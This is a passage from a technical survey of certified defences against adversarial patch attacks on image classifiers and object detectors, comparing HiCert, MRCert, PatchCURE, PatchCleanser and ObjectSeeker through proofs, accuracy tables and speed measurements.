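| HiCert, τ = 0.7 | 81.2 | 51.5 | 37.6 | 96.6 |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0 | 42.4 | 48.6 | 97.5 |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 82.4 | 13.7 | 83.4 | 98.6 |

Zhou and colleagues give a clean accuracy of 82.5% for every row because they don't count false alerts as errors. If false alerts do count as errors, as in McCoyd and colleagues' method, clean accuracy is the "correct without an alert" column, and HiCert has lower clean accuracy than simple agreement at every threshold shown.

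HiCert also certifies some images whose masked predictions don't all agree. Every one of these images triggers an alert even without a patch, because at least one of its masked predictions is wrong and has low confidence. For these images, HiCert adds a guarantee that a patch can't both make the label wrong and turn off the alert. This is useful at a security checkpoint where staff can inspect flagged images, but less so for a system that has to act on most images by itself.

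PatchGuard++ instead ignores low-confidence disagreements. With the same transformer and a threshold of 0.8, its false alert rate was 0.7%, but it certified only 42.4% of photographs.

Zhou and colleagues also generated actual patches, using an attack with full access to the network. They counted an image as defended only if the detector caught every harmful version the attack produced. In one ImageNet test, HiCert defended 94% of images with τ at 0.8, compared with 67.2% for agreement. Across three datasets (ImageNet, small photographs in 100 classes, and German traffic signs), HiCert defended over 80% of images, with patches up to 96×96 pixels. The patches were digital, so the tests don't cover printing, lighting or viewing angle.

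HiCert needs the same masked predictions as simple agreement and took 0.16 seconds per image with 36 masks. Some images remain uncertified even with τ at 0.9. Many of them show two objects, so when a mask covers one, the model confidently predicts the other.

### Why PatchCleanser cannot certify a patched image

Strip voting can sometimes certify a camera image that already has a patch on it, but PatchCleanser's condition fails on the images where such a certificate would matter most. Zhou and colleagues prove this in their paper on MRCert, a masking defence designed for patched images.

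Two-mask correctness refers to the correct label y, which is unknown in deployment. The obvious substitute is f(x), the network's own prediction on the whole image x. The condition becomes

f(x under M1 and M2) = f(x) for every pair of masks M1 and M2.

Suppose a clean image x meets this condition, and an attacker makes a patched version x' with f(x') ≠ f(x). Some mask m\* hides the patch completely, so x' and x have the same pixels under m\*. The pair can be the same mask twice, so the condition on x gives

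f(x' under m\*) = f(x under m\*) = f(x) ≠ f(x').

But x' can be certified only if the prediction under m\* equals f(x'), and this condition fails for every successful attack on a certified image. PatchCleanser may still return the right label, but the user gets no proof that the label is right.

Replacing f(x') with the label that PatchCleanser recovers would avoid the contradiction, but it would rarely help. The network would have to predict the recovered label under every pair of masks, including pairs that leave the whole patch visible. This happens only if the patch makes the network misclassify the full image but none of the masked ones.

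Designing PatchCleanser for two patches doesn't solve the problem either. It then has to search for the right label with pairs of masks and test each pair with two more masks. This protects clean images against two patches, but a certificate still requires agreement with the prediction on the whole image, so certification fails once a patch has changed that prediction.

### How MRCert uses up to four masks

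MRCert applies different tests depending on how many patches the image seems to have:

1. If the predictions under all pairs of masks match the prediction on the whole image, return that label.
2. Otherwise, look for one mask whose label stays the same whichever two masks are added to it. If there is one, return its label.
3. Otherwise, look for a pair of different masks whose label stays the same whichever two masks are added. If there is one, return its label.
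4. If none of these tests succeeds, return the prediction on the whole image.

Clean images should stop at step 1 and successfully patched ones at step 2. Step 3 is needed for the certificate. To certify an image that already has a patch, MRCert has to prove that adding another patch would not change its answer, so the proof must cover images with two patches.

MRCert certifies a label returned at step 1 if the predictions under all combinations of three masks match it. It certifies a label returned at step 2 if the prediction under some mask M1 stays the same whichever three masks are added. It never certifies labels returned at step 3 or 4.

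In the proof for a patched image, let "dog" be the label the model predicts with M1 and any three added masks. The attacker adds another patch, and some mask M2 hides it. With M1 and M2 both in place, the new patch can't affect the prediction, so the model still predicts "dog" whichever two further masks are added.

Any label that MRCert could return at steps 1 to 3 must therefore be "dog". At step 1, the returned label has to match the prediction under M1 and M2, which is "dog". At step 2, it has to stay the same when MRCert adds M1 and M2 to the chosen mask, and the result is again "dog". The same holds for any pair at step 3. MRCert never gets to step 4, because M1 and M2 pass the test at step 3. (If M1 happens to hide the new patch too, M1 passes at step 2.)

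Like strip voting's run-time check, the certificate also proves that the unknown clean image would have received the same label, though that label may be wrong.

### What the 35.1% measures

Zhou and colleagues optimised a 16×16 patch, covering about 0.5% of the image, for each of 500 ImageNet photographs. The attack ran 150 steps from each of 80 random starts and kept the worst result. The undefended network still classified 14.6% of the patched images correctly and misclassified the other 427. MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1% of those 427, or about 150 images. PatchCURE, a faster defence related to PatchCleanser and with the same kind of condition, certified none of them, as the proof implies.

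MRCert returned the right label for 62.4% of the 500 patched images, slightly fewer than PatchCURE's 67.6%. With 32×32 patches, the attack fooled the network on every photograph. MRCert certified the right label for 24.8% of these images, and its accuracy fell to 49.0%, compared with 62.2% for PatchCURE.

These shares depend on the attack. Zhou and colleagues optimised the patches against the network alone, but an attacker who knows about MRCert could instead try to prevent a certificate, so they also calculated a guaranteed minimum. If the predictions on a clean image are correct under all combinations of four masks, MRCert will return and certify the correct label whatever patch the attacker adds. This is because the mask that hides the patch can serve as M1, and adding three more masks cannot change the label predicted under it.

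The table gives results for the whole ImageNet validation set as percentages. The last column, round-trip certified accuracy, is the share of images with this stronger guarantee. VOT is a strip-voting defence with the run-time check added.

| Defence | Patch | Clean | Certified | Certified even after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOT | 16×16 | 71.4 | 50.9 | 30.5 |
| PatchCURE | 16×16 | 81.6 | 63.5 | impossible |
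| MRCert | 16×16 | 81.3 | 57.8 | 38.7 |
| VOT | 32×32 | 71.4 | 41.2 | 12.1 |
| PatchCURE | 32×32 | 81.4 | 53.4 | impossible |
| MRCert | 32×32 | 81.3 | 39.5 | 15.6 |

The guaranteed 38.7% is higher than the measured 35.1% because it is a share of all images, while the measured figure is a share of only those where the patch fooled the network. Of all 500 patched images, MRCert certified 44.2% with the correct label.

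MRCert keeps almost all of PatchCURE's clean accuracy, but certifies fewer clean images, because predictions have to agree under three masks instead of two. Against 32×32 patches, the share of clean images it certifies is 14 percentage points lower. VOT certifies slightly more clean images at that size, but its clean accuracy is ten points lower.

### The cost of extra masks

MRCert makes more masked predictions than PatchCURE. With PatchCleanser's 36 masks, checking all combinations of up to four would take 66,711 predictions, about 100 times as many as checking combinations of up to two. Zhou and colleagues avoid most of this computation by applying the masks halfway through the layers of PatchCURE's modified transformer, so the early layers presumably don't process the image again for every combination.

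Certifying the 50,000 validation images took 34 hours on one RTX 3090 graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image. Zhou and colleagues compare this with 38 to 40 hours for PatchCleanser, which masks the pixels. The speed therefore seems to come from PatchCURE's network and would probably not carry over to an arbitrary classifier.

They used PatchCURE's standard training, which shows the network at most two masks at a time. Training with three or four might raise the certified figures, but large patches would remain difficult. MRCert's stronger guarantee for one patch requires the same agreement as PatchCURE's certificate for two, and PatchCURE certified no ImageNet photographs against two patches of 48×48 pixels or more. At those sizes, MRCert therefore could not guarantee a certificate for any photograph after an attacker adds a patch.

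## PatchCURE: robustness, accuracy and speed measured together

Zhou and colleagues built MRCert on a network from *PatchCURE*, which Chong Xiang and others presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2024. *PatchCURE* addresses the three-way trade-off between certified accuracy, clean accuracy and computation that Xiang and colleagues described in their 2023 survey. PatchGuard and BagCert are fast but much less accurate than PatchCleanser, which has to run the network dozens of times for every image. In the survey, Xiang and colleagues asked whether the masked predictions could be approximated with less computation. PatchCURE saves time by applying the masks partway through the network.

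### Masking the features instead of the pixels

PatchCleanser runs the whole network again for every mask. PatchCURE splits the network after layer k and runs the first k layers once, on the unmasked image, to produce a grid of features. It then applies double masking to this grid, so only the remaining layers run again for each mask.

Masking works only if the patch has affected a small part of the grid by the time the mask is applied. In an ordinary vision transformer, self-attention combines information from all the tokens, so a patch that covers one token can change every token in the next layer. A mask would then have to hide the whole grid to remove the patch's influence. PatchCURE therefore gives the first k layers small receptive fields, while the remaining layers can still combine information from the whole image.

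PatchCURE's proof combines two earlier ones. PatchGuard's formula gives the largest block of features that the patch can affect. PatchCURE then treats the feature grid as an image and the block as a patch. Double masking works with any classifier, including the later layers of a network, so the image is certified if those layers return the correct label under every pair of masks. The proof assumes that the attacker can set the features in the block to any values, although a real patch can produce only some of them.

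### Local attention

Xiang and colleagues mainly used ViT-B, a transformer with 12 attention layers that divides a 224×224 photograph into a 14×14 grid of tokens. In their version, ViT-SRF (for "small receptive field"), the early layers use local attention: the tokens are divided into fixed groups, and each token receives information only from its own group. Because these layers all use the same groups, the receptive field does not grow with depth, unlike in a convolutional network.

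They tried three kinds of group:

- 14×2 tokens, a strip 32 pixels wide and as tall as the photograph
- 14×1 tokens, a strip 16 pixels wide
- 2×2 tokens, a square of 32×32 pixels

A 32×32 patch can touch at most two of the seven wide strips, so six masks, each hiding two neighbouring strips, cover every patch position. The patch can touch at most three of the 14 narrow strips, so twelve masks are enough. With squares, it can touch at most a 2×2 block of the 49, which takes 36 masks, the same number as PatchCleanser's usual grid.

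Local attention compares fewer pairs of tokens, 2,646 with wide strips instead of 19,110. But the network also has to rearrange the tokens into groups, which takes up most of the time saved. Without a defence, the network with wide strips processed 195 images per second, compared with 192 for the ordinary ViT-B.

PatchCURE also works with convolutional networks, using BagNet's layers before the split and ResNet-50's after it. With either design, Xiang and colleagues hid random parts of the feature grid during training so that the later layers learned to handle masked features.

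### Moving the split

The table shows how the split point affects a network with wide strips. Accuracies are percentages of ImageNet photographs, and the certificates are for one patch covering 2% of the image.

| Layers before the split (k) | Clean | Certified | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.2 | 47.8 | 19.7 |
| 6 | 81.8 | 47.5 | 34.4 |
| 9 | 80.0 | 46.7 | 58.4 |
| 11 | 79.1 | 45.9 | 109.0 |
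| 12 | 78.3 | 44.2 | 189.9 |

With k = 9, an image goes through the first nine layers once and the last three six times. That makes 27 layer passes instead of 12, or 2.25 times the computation of an undefended network. The measured figure was 2.8 times, presumably because some images needed a second round of masks. With k = 12, all the attention layers come before the split, so the network repeats only the feature averaging and the linear classifier, which take almost no time.

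At the other end, with k = 0, PatchCURE applies the masks before the first attention layer, as PatchCleanser does in effect. But with wide strips it certified only 47.8% of photographs, far below PatchCleanser's 61.1%. No local attention is left at this setting, so the shape of the groups can matter only through the masks. Two masks made of wide strips can hide 57% of the photograph, while two made of squares hide at most 16%. With squares and k = 0, PatchCURE certified 61.6% at 2.0 images per second, practically the same result as PatchCleanser. With narrow strips, it certified 53.8% at 8.3 images per second.

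Moving the split therefore changes speed greatly but certified accuracy only slightly, at least with wide strips. To reach PatchCleanser's certified accuracy, the defender also has to use more and smaller masks.

### The ImageNet comparison

Xiang and colleagues measured the speed of PatchCURE and the earlier recovery defences on the same RTX A4000 graphics card. All certified accuracies are for one square patch covering 2% of the photograph, at any position.

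| Defence | Clean | Certified | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ViT-B) | 83.7 | 0 | 191.7 |
| PatchCleanser | 82.5 | 61.1 | 2.1 |
| PatchCleanser, faster setting | 82.0 | 55.1 | 12.5 |
| PatchCURE, wide strips, k = 12 | 78.3 | 44.2 | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE, narrow strips, k = 12 | 76.3 | 47.1 | 182.0 |
| PatchCURE, squares, k = 12 | 71.3 | 46.8 | 158.1 |
| PatchCURE, BagNet-17, k = 50 | 65.4 | 44.1 | 115.1 |
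| ECViT | 78.6 | 41.7 | 2.3 |
| ViP | 75.8 | 40.4 | 0.8 |
| Smoothed ViT | 73.2 | 38.2 | 0.8 |
| Smoothed ViT, faster setting | 67.3 | 33.0 | 20.5 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6 | 26.0 | 177.4 |
| BagCert | 45.3 | 22.7 | 181.4 |
| De-randomized smoothing | 44.4 | 14.0 | 1.5 |
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5 | 7.1 | 181.5 |

With wide strips and k = 12, PatchCURE is about 90 times as fast as PatchCleanser, but its certified accuracy is 17 points lower. Its speed is close to PatchGuard's, and its certified accuracy is 18 points higher. PatchCleanser is the only earlier defence in the table that certifies more images than PatchCURE does at its fast settings.

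PatchCleanser's figures are slightly lower here than in its own paper because Xiang and colleagues trained every PatchCURE and PatchCleanser network only on the standard ImageNet training set. The original PatchCleanser transformer was also trained on a larger set of photographs.

The interval method of Chiang and colleagues is missing from the comparison because it takes too much computation to scale to ImageNet, so it has no accuracy figures there. The speed column would not show this problem because it excludes training and certification.

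### How reliable the speeds are

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Artifact Appendix*, state that their published code reproduces the accuracy and speed results in the main part of the paper. ECViT, ViP and BagCert had no public code, so they wrote their own versions to measure speed and copied the accuracies from the original papers. Measuring speed this way seems reasonable, because they found that a network's weights hardly affect how fast it runs.

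The speeds for strip voting are probably too low. Smoothed ViT took 1,577 milliseconds for one photograph, or about 7 milliseconds for each of its 224 strips. An undefended ViT-B takes 7.5 milliseconds for a whole photograph, so the test seems to have processed the strips one after another. Salman and colleagues processed 1,024 photographs in 58.7 seconds with the same setting, or about 17 per second. They used a faster graphics card, an A100, but that is unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference. Even at 17 photographs per second, Smoothed ViT would be much slower than PatchCURE's fast settings and would certify fewer images.

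PatchCleanser's speed disadvantage also depends on the batch size. The table uses batches of four photographs, with which the undefended transformer is about 91 times as fast as PatchCleanser. With one photograph at a time, it is 57 times as fast. The gap is smaller because a single photograph doesn't keep the graphics card busy in an undefended network, whereas PatchCleanser has dozens of masked copies to process.

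Small differences among the fast defences mean little. Another table in the paper gives PatchGuard's speed as 162.9 images per second instead of 177.4.

All the speeds are for clean images. An attack that forces a second round of masks slows PatchCleanser down, but with k = 12 the extra predictions take almost no time, so PatchCURE should be nearly as fast under attack.

### Latency and memory

For applications such as driving, the delay for a single image may matter more than the number processed per second. With wide strips and k = 12, PatchCURE took 10.3 milliseconds per photograph, compared with 7.5 for the undefended ViT-B, 11.5 for PatchGuard and 461 for PatchCleanser. These times are for a workstation graphics card, and Xiang and colleagues leave tests on the smaller processors inside devices to future work.

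PatchCURE used 362 megabytes of graphics memory at k = 12, almost exactly as much as the undefended network, while PatchCleanser used 2,303. Moving the split back by one layer raised PatchCURE's memory use to 514 megabytes, but much of that increase arose because the researchers had optimised the code only for k = 12. Smoothed ViT used slightly less memory than the undefended network, which fits with its processing a few strips at a time.

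A defender who can accept slower inference can use a larger network instead of an earlier split. ViT-Large, with all 24 attention layers before the split, reached 80.3% clean and 47.7% certified accuracy at 58.0 images per second. ViT-B with k = 9 was about as fast and almost as accurate, and used 516 megabytes of memory instead of 1,203.

### Receptive field, training or masking?

PatchGuard and PatchCURE differ in more than speed, so the main table doesn't show why one certifies more images than the other. In an appendix, Xiang and colleagues ran PatchGuard's robust masking on PatchCURE's networks. The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent, with all the backbone layers before the split.

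| Network | No defence, clean | PatchGuard's masking | PatchCURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-17 | 67.3 | 60.4 / 27.6 | 65.4 / 44.1 |
| BagNet-33 | 73.0 | 67.2 / 24.0 | 70.8 / 42.2 |
| BagNet-45 | 74.7 | 67.9 / 16.0 | 72.4 / 34.9 |
| ViT-SRF, squares | 72.7 | 69.6 / 33.0 | 71.3 / 46.8 |
| ViT-SRF, narrow strips | 77.4 | 75.2 / 29.9 | 76.3 / 47.1 |
| ViT-SRF, wide strips | 79.4 | 76.9 / 23.1 | 78.3 / 44.2 |

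(The appendix swaps PatchCURE's certified accuracies for BagNet-17 and BagNet-33. The table above follows the main part of the paper, and the conclusions are the same either way.)

With the same receptive field of 17 pixels, PatchCURE certifies 44.1% of images and the original PatchGuard 26.0%. Better training of BagNet-17 raised PatchGuard's figure only to 27.6%, while replacing its masking with double masking added more than 16 points. BagNet's small receptive field alone therefore doesn't explain PatchGuard's low certified accuracy.

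The certification conditions help explain the gain. PatchGuard masks each class separately. In the worst case, the true class loses its evidence in both the attacked block and the window that PatchGuard masks, but the proof removes the rival's evidence only from the block. Double masking applies the same two masks to both classes, so the rival also loses its evidence in both places. If local evidence is never negative, as in PatchGuard, every image that meets PatchGuard's condition also meets the two-mask condition, and other images may meet only the two-mask condition.

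Training may also explain part of the gap. PatchCURE trains with random masks, which suit double masking, whereas PatchGuard's original training masked the window with the most evidence for the true class.

Better training had a larger effect on clean accuracy. Without a defence, the BagNet-17 in the PatchGuard paper classified 56.5% of photographs correctly, and the retrained one classified 67.3%. The same training approach raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 80.1%, so the gap between the two networks shrank from almost 20 points to about 13.

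### What a small receptive field costs

In a 2023 survey, Xiang and colleagues called the conflict between robustness and clean performance in defences with small receptive fields "seemingly unresolvable". The ordinary ViT-B reaches 83.7% clean accuracy. Limiting its receptive field lowers this by about four points, to 79.4% for ViT-SRF with wide strips, and adding a defence lowers it further to 78.3%.

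The conflict has become smaller, but the receptive fields described as small now cover more of the image. A wide strip contains 7,168 pixels, a seventh of the photograph, while each BagNet-17 feature depends on 289 pixels. When the receptive fields are about the same size, the transformer has no clear advantage in clean accuracy. ViT-SRF with 32×32 squares reaches 72.7%, and BagNet-33, whose receptive field is 33×33, reaches 73.0%. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from the tall strips, which are more likely to include part of the object.

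Smoothed ViT, which votes over similar strips, has clean accuracy five points lower than PatchCURE with wide strips, possibly because a vote records only the winning class in each strip. PatchCURE averages the features of all the visible strips before it chooses a label, so several pieces of weak evidence can add up.

### As the patch grows

PatchCURE's fast settings lose their advantage over the slower PatchCleanser when patches are large. Xiang and colleagues tested patches up to 192×192 pixels. As patches grew, certified accuracy fell fastest for wide strips with k = 12, more slowly for squares and most slowly for PatchCleanser.

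The reason is how much of the photograph the masks can hide. The table gives the largest percentage that two masks can hide, calculated from the mask formulas.

| Masks | 16×16 patch | 32×32 patch | 64×64 patch | 96×96 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser, 36 masks | 10 | 16 | 32 | 54 |
| PatchCURE, squares | 16 | 16 | 37 | 63 |
| PatchCURE, narrow strips | 29 | 43 | 71 | 100 |
| PatchCURE, wide strips | 57 | 57 | 86 | 100 |

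With wide strips, two masks can hide everything once the patch is 66 pixels wide. The network would then have to classify an empty grid, so practically no image can get a certificate. With narrow strips, this happens at 82 pixels. In strip voting with strips 37 pixels wide, a patch of 76 pixels can change half the votes, so even a unanimous vote is not enough for a certificate. These limits may be why the fast PatchCURE settings beat Smoothed ViT at almost every patch size rather than at every one.

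*PatchCURE* recommends choosing the smallest receptive field that still gives acceptable clean accuracy. With k = 12, going from wide strips to squares lowers clean accuracy by seven points but raises certified accuracy against 2% patches by 2.6 points. The defence also works much better against large patches.

To certify a photograph against two patches, the network must classify it correctly under every combination of four masks. With squares and k = 12, Xiang and colleagues certified 34.9% of photographs against two 32×32 patches, compared with 46.8% against one. Wide strips could not have worked, because four masks that each cover two strips can hide all seven.

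### Other datasets

PatchCURE's ImageNet results don't fully carry over to CIFAR-10. With images enlarged to 224×224 pixels, PatchCURE with wide strips and k = 12 reached 95.3% clean and 67.6% certified accuracy. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy was 86.5%, 19 points higher. ECViT also did better, at 76.4%, although PatchCURE's fast settings beat it on ImageNet. ECViT's figure is for 4×4 patches, which cover 1.6% of the image instead of 2%, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

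On house numbers, PatchCURE with wide strips and k = 6 classified 95.7% of clean images correctly but certified only 33.8%. Two wide masks can easily hide the digit in the middle of the image. PatchCleanser, using a transformer, had certified 71.7% against slightly larger patches.

### A fast detector

PatchCURE can also detect attacks without recovering the label. In this mode, it makes one round of masked predictions, as in Minority Reports, and raises an alert if they disagree. With wide strips and k = 12, the detector certified 64.7% of ImageNet photographs at 197 images per second. PatchGuard++, the earlier fast detector, certified 49.8% at 151 images per second. Minority Reports with an ordinary ViT-B certified 74.3%, but at only 2.5 images per second.

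Clean accuracy is also 64.7%, because false alerts count as errors. On the same network, detection has about 20 points higher certified accuracy than recovery, but almost 14 points lower clean accuracy.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Several newer papers report better results or faster certification, but their defenses don't offer the same guarantee. CertMask, by Lyu and colleagues, seems to support only detection, and HiCert, by Zhou and colleagues, is explicitly a detector.

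Two papers extend recovery to other tasks. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* requires only that the correct label be among a model's k most likely labels, which is weaker than requiring it to rank first. *PatchDEMUX* extends single-label defences such as PatchCleanser to photographs with several correct labels by treating each label as a separate yes-or-no question.

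MRCert has the threat model closest to PatchCURE's, recovery from one square patch on ImageNet, but it certifies fewer clean images than PatchCURE, so it does not improve the trade-off between accuracy and speed. Zhou and colleagues measured 53.4% for PatchCURE against 32×32 patches, close to the original result for narrow strips with an early split.

Greedy Cutout, a 2023 training method from Saha and colleagues, is still the most direct improvement for this threat model. It lets PatchCleanser certify more images without adding predictions at run time.

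## Which attacks each family covers

Most results for PatchCURE and its competitors assume a single square patch of known size. A real attacker might use two patches, use a larger one than the defender expected, or alter the whole image. The table shows which attacks each family's proof covers. "In principle" means that the proof is valid but may take too much computation or certify few images.

| Attack | Bound propagation | Small receptive fields | Masking |
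|---|---|---|---|
| Faint change to every pixel (ℓ∞) | yes | no | no |
| Small total change (ℓ2) | yes | no | no |
| Scattered pixels | yes | a few pixels | in principle |
| One patch of known size | on small images | yes | yes |
| A patch larger than assumed | no | no | no |
| Several patches | in principle | small ones | yes, with many more predictions |
| Rotation or brightness change | in principle | no | no |
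| A patch plus faint noise elsewhere | in principle | no | no |

### Changes to the whole image

The proofs for small receptive fields and masking don't cover faint noise added to every pixel, because the noise affects every feature and no mask can hide all of it. PatchCleanser, a masking defense, runs on ordinary networks that such noise easily fools, so it is probably vulnerable to this attack in practice.

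Bound propagation only needs a simple set, such as a box, that contains every image the attacker can make. It can therefore cover ℓ2 attacks, in which any pixel may change but the squares of all the changes add up to at most ρ². The value of a first-layer neuron with weights w then changes by at most ρ√(Σw²), and later layers can use ordinary intervals. Using a box that lets every pixel change by up to ρ gives the looser bound ρΣ|w|, which is three times as large for a filter with nine equal weights.

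Randomized smoothing, which lies outside the three families, also certifies against ℓ2 attacks if the defender alters the copies by adding noise. Cullen and colleagues give the certified radius as

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is a lower bound on the winning class's share of the vote, p₂ is an upper bound on the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and bounds of 90% and 10%, r is about 0.64. On a CIFAR-10 image, this radius covers every ℓ∞ change of up to 2/255, because moving all 3,072 colour values by that amount gives an ℓ2 distance of 0.43. But it doesn't cover changing a single colour value from 0 to 1, which is a distance of 1.

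A brightness change adds the same amount to every pixel. It fits inside an ℓ∞ box, but the box also contains images in which some pixels get lighter and others darker. A verifier can get tighter bounds by treating the brightness shift as the network's only input. For example, if a neuron has weights 0.5 and −0.4 and pixels can shift by up to 0.1, the box allows the neuron's value to change by up to 0.09, while a shared shift changes it by at most 0.01 because the two weights mostly cancel.

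Rotation is harder to enclose in a box. Turning a 224×224 photograph by one degree moves the pixels at the middle of each side by about two pixels. Near a sharp edge, this can change a pixel from black to white, which is far more than an ordinary ε allows. Cullen and colleagues warn that ℓp certificates are unlikely to cover rotation or translation. A verifier can split the range of angles into small intervals and compute a box for each, but this takes many more passes.

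### Larger patches and scattered pixels

A certificate no longer holds if the patch is even slightly larger than the defender assumed, although the attack may still fail. In PatchCleanser (Xiang et al.), the proof requires the defender's estimate of the patch size to be large enough. With a 6×6 grid of masks designed for 32×32 patches, one mask hides columns 0 to 63 and the next starts at column 33. A patch 33 pixels wide that starts at column 32 sticks out of both by one pixel. A 64×64 patch fits under a mask at only 36 of its 25,921 possible positions.

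Strip voting is easier to adapt, because only its certificate depends on the patch size. With strips 19 pixels wide, certifying against a 64×64 patch instead of a 32×32 one raises the lead the top class needs from more than 100 of the 224 votes to more than 164.

Scattered pixels can affect many features or votes. In BagNet-17, one pixel can affect nine features, so four pixels far apart can affect 36, as many as a 32×32 patch. Under a voting rule that only counts corrupted features, the winning class would need the same lead against both attacks. PatchGuard's masking doesn't work against scattered pixels, because it relies on the corrupted features forming one block. Strip voting tolerates fewer scattered pixels. On CIFAR-10 with strips of width 4, two pixels can affect eight votes, as many as a 5×5 patch. Four pixels can affect 16 of the 32 votes, which makes a certificate practically impossible.

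A masking defence can treat four scattered pixels as four tiny patches. Most of the image stays visible, but recovery with 36 masks would take about 41 million predictions per image. Bound propagation handles scattered pixels better, using either Chiang and colleagues' sparse bound or the covering designs of later verifiers.

### What a second patch costs

A masking defence against two patches has to replace each single mask with a pair. Zhou and colleagues point out that detection then needs two masks at a time and recovery needs four.

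For t patches, detection uses up to t masks at a time and recovery up to 2t. If the defence has n masks, the number of predictions needed to check every combination of up to q masks is

C(n, 1) + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, q),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i masks from n. For the usual 36 masks, this gives:

| Patches | Masks at a time for detection | Predictions | Masks at a time for recovery | Predictions |
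|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 36 | 2 | 666 |
| 2 | 2 | 666 | 4 | 66,711 |
| 3 | 3 | 7,806 | 6 | 2,391,495 |

These prediction counts are for certifying one image. At the speed of the transformer in PatchCleanser's tests, 66,711 predictions would take about 19 minutes. Classifying an ordinary photograph takes fewer predictions, but the first round alone would need 666. Recovery also becomes less accurate, because four masks of 64×64 pixels can hide about a third of the photograph.

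A voting defence needs no new predictions to cover a second patch, but the number of affected votes doubles. With strips 19 pixels wide, two 32×32 patches can affect 100 of the 224 votes, so the winning class needs a lead of more than 200. Bound propagation becomes harder with two patches because it has to check every pair of positions. A 5×5 patch has 784 possible positions on a CIFAR-10 image, which make about 307,000 pairs.

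In their 2023 survey, Xiang and colleagues list only three defences with non-trivial certified results against two patches: PatchCleanser, ViP and ObjectSeeker. They list five for patches covering more than 10% of the image.

### A patch and faint noise together

Separate certificates against a patch and against faint noise don't guarantee robustness to both at once. In the earlier strip-voting example, "dog" beats "cat" by 25 votes to 7, and a 5×5 patch can narrow this to 17 to 15. If faint noise can switch two other votes from "dog" to "cat", "dog" still wins 23 to 9 against the noise alone but loses 17 to 15 against both.

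Bound propagation can describe the combined attack with a single box. Pixels inside the patch get the interval from 0 to 1, and every other pixel gets its original value plus or minus ε. Each interval is at least as wide as it would be for either attack alone, so the method can certify only images that it would also certify against each attack separately.

Bound propagation can also repair PatchCleanser's proof. The defender would certify every copy of the image with one or two masks against faint noise, instead of only checking that the network labels it correctly. When a mask hides the patch, only faint noise would remain, and the network would provably give the right label. The rest of the proof would work as before. But this takes up to 666 ℓ∞ certificates per image. At the 47 seconds per certificate that Kaulen and colleagues measured for MTL-IBP at ε = 2/255, a single image could take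 almost nine hours. The defence would also lose its main advantage, because the classifier would have to be one of the less accurate networks trained for ℓ∞ certification.

### ObjectSeeker and hidden objects

An object detector draws a labelled box around each object it finds. In a hiding attack, a patch makes the detector miss an object, such as a pedestrian in front of a car. The patch doesn't have to touch the object. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) proposes a masking defence against these attacks that doesn't require knowing the patch's size, shape or position.

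ObjectSeeker divides the image with 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines. For each line, it masks one side and runs an ordinary detector on the rest, then does the same with the other side. This gives 120 masked images. If a line doesn't cross the patch, one of its two masks covers the whole patch. For example, if the patch is to the left of a pedestrian, a mask over the left part of the image hides the patch and leaves the pedestrian visible.

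PatchCleanser needs a second round of masks to choose between conflicting labels. ObjectSeeker only has to prevent missed objects, so it can combine the boxes from all the masked images instead of choosing between them. To avoid returning dozens of boxes for each object, it deletes a box from a masked image if a box with the same label from the unmasked image covers more than 60% of it. It then merges the remaining masked-image boxes that overlap.

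An attacker might use this step to delete a correct box. The proof therefore calculates how much of the object must still be covered if that happens. Let G be the object's true box and B a box found on an image where a mask hides the patch. Any box that replaces B must cover more than 0.6 of B's area. Some of that overlap may lie outside the object, but no more than the part of B that is outside G. The replacement therefore covers more than

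(0.6 × area of B − area of B outside G) / area of G

of the object. If G contains 10,000 pixels and B contains 6,500, of which 500 lie outside G, the guarantee is 34%. ObjectSeeker certifies the object if, for every allowed patch position, some mask that hides the patch gives a box for which this value is above a threshold T.

In the main tests, T is zero, so the certificate only guarantees a box with the right label that covers some part of the object. The box can be any size, so one around the whole image would count. ObjectSeeker also keeps detections from images where the patch is visible, so an attacker can add boxes for objects that don't exist, which could make a car brake for no reason.

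For patches far from the object, Xiang and colleagues also tested a version that limits both missing and excess area by requiring the two boxes' overlap to be more than half of the total area they cover. It certified about 50% of objects on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with 20 kinds of object, and about 40% on COCO, which has 80 kinds.

The table shows results for the looser guarantee against a square patch covering 1% of the image, using the detector YOLOR. Clean performance is average precision, which summarises what share of the detector's boxes are correct as it finds more of the objects. Certified recall is the percentage of objects with a certificate. Xiang and colleagues measured it at settings where the detector found 80% of the objects in clean VOC images and 60% in clean COCO images. A patch counts as far away if it is more than 10% of the image's width and height from the object.

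| Defence and dataset | Clean | Certified, patch far away | Patch close by | Patch on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, VOC | 94.3 | – | – | – |
| ObjectSeeker, VOC | 92.9 | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 |
| DetectorGuard, VOC | 93.0 | 32.7 | 25.1 | 12.0 |
| None, COCO | 70.3 | – | – | – |
| ObjectSeeker, COCO | 69.3 | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |
| DetectorGuard, COCO | 69.6 | 13.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |

ObjectSeeker loses only about one point of clean performance and certifies more objects than DetectorGuard at every distance. But Xiang and colleagues found that certified recall against a patch at any position is the same as against a patch on the object. The certified recall to compare with the classification results, where the attacker can choose any position, is therefore 18.0% on VOC and 15.5% on COCO.

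As the patch grew from 1% to 10% of the image, certified recall barely changed for patches near the object or far from it, but gradually fell for patches on it. For rectangular patches covering 1% of the image and up to 16 times as long as they were wide, certified recall on VOC stayed between 16.8% and 21.3%, even when the patch was on the object. The defender doesn't have to change any settings for these attacks, but the certificate still depends on a stated patch size and shape, since no proof can cover an attacker without limits.

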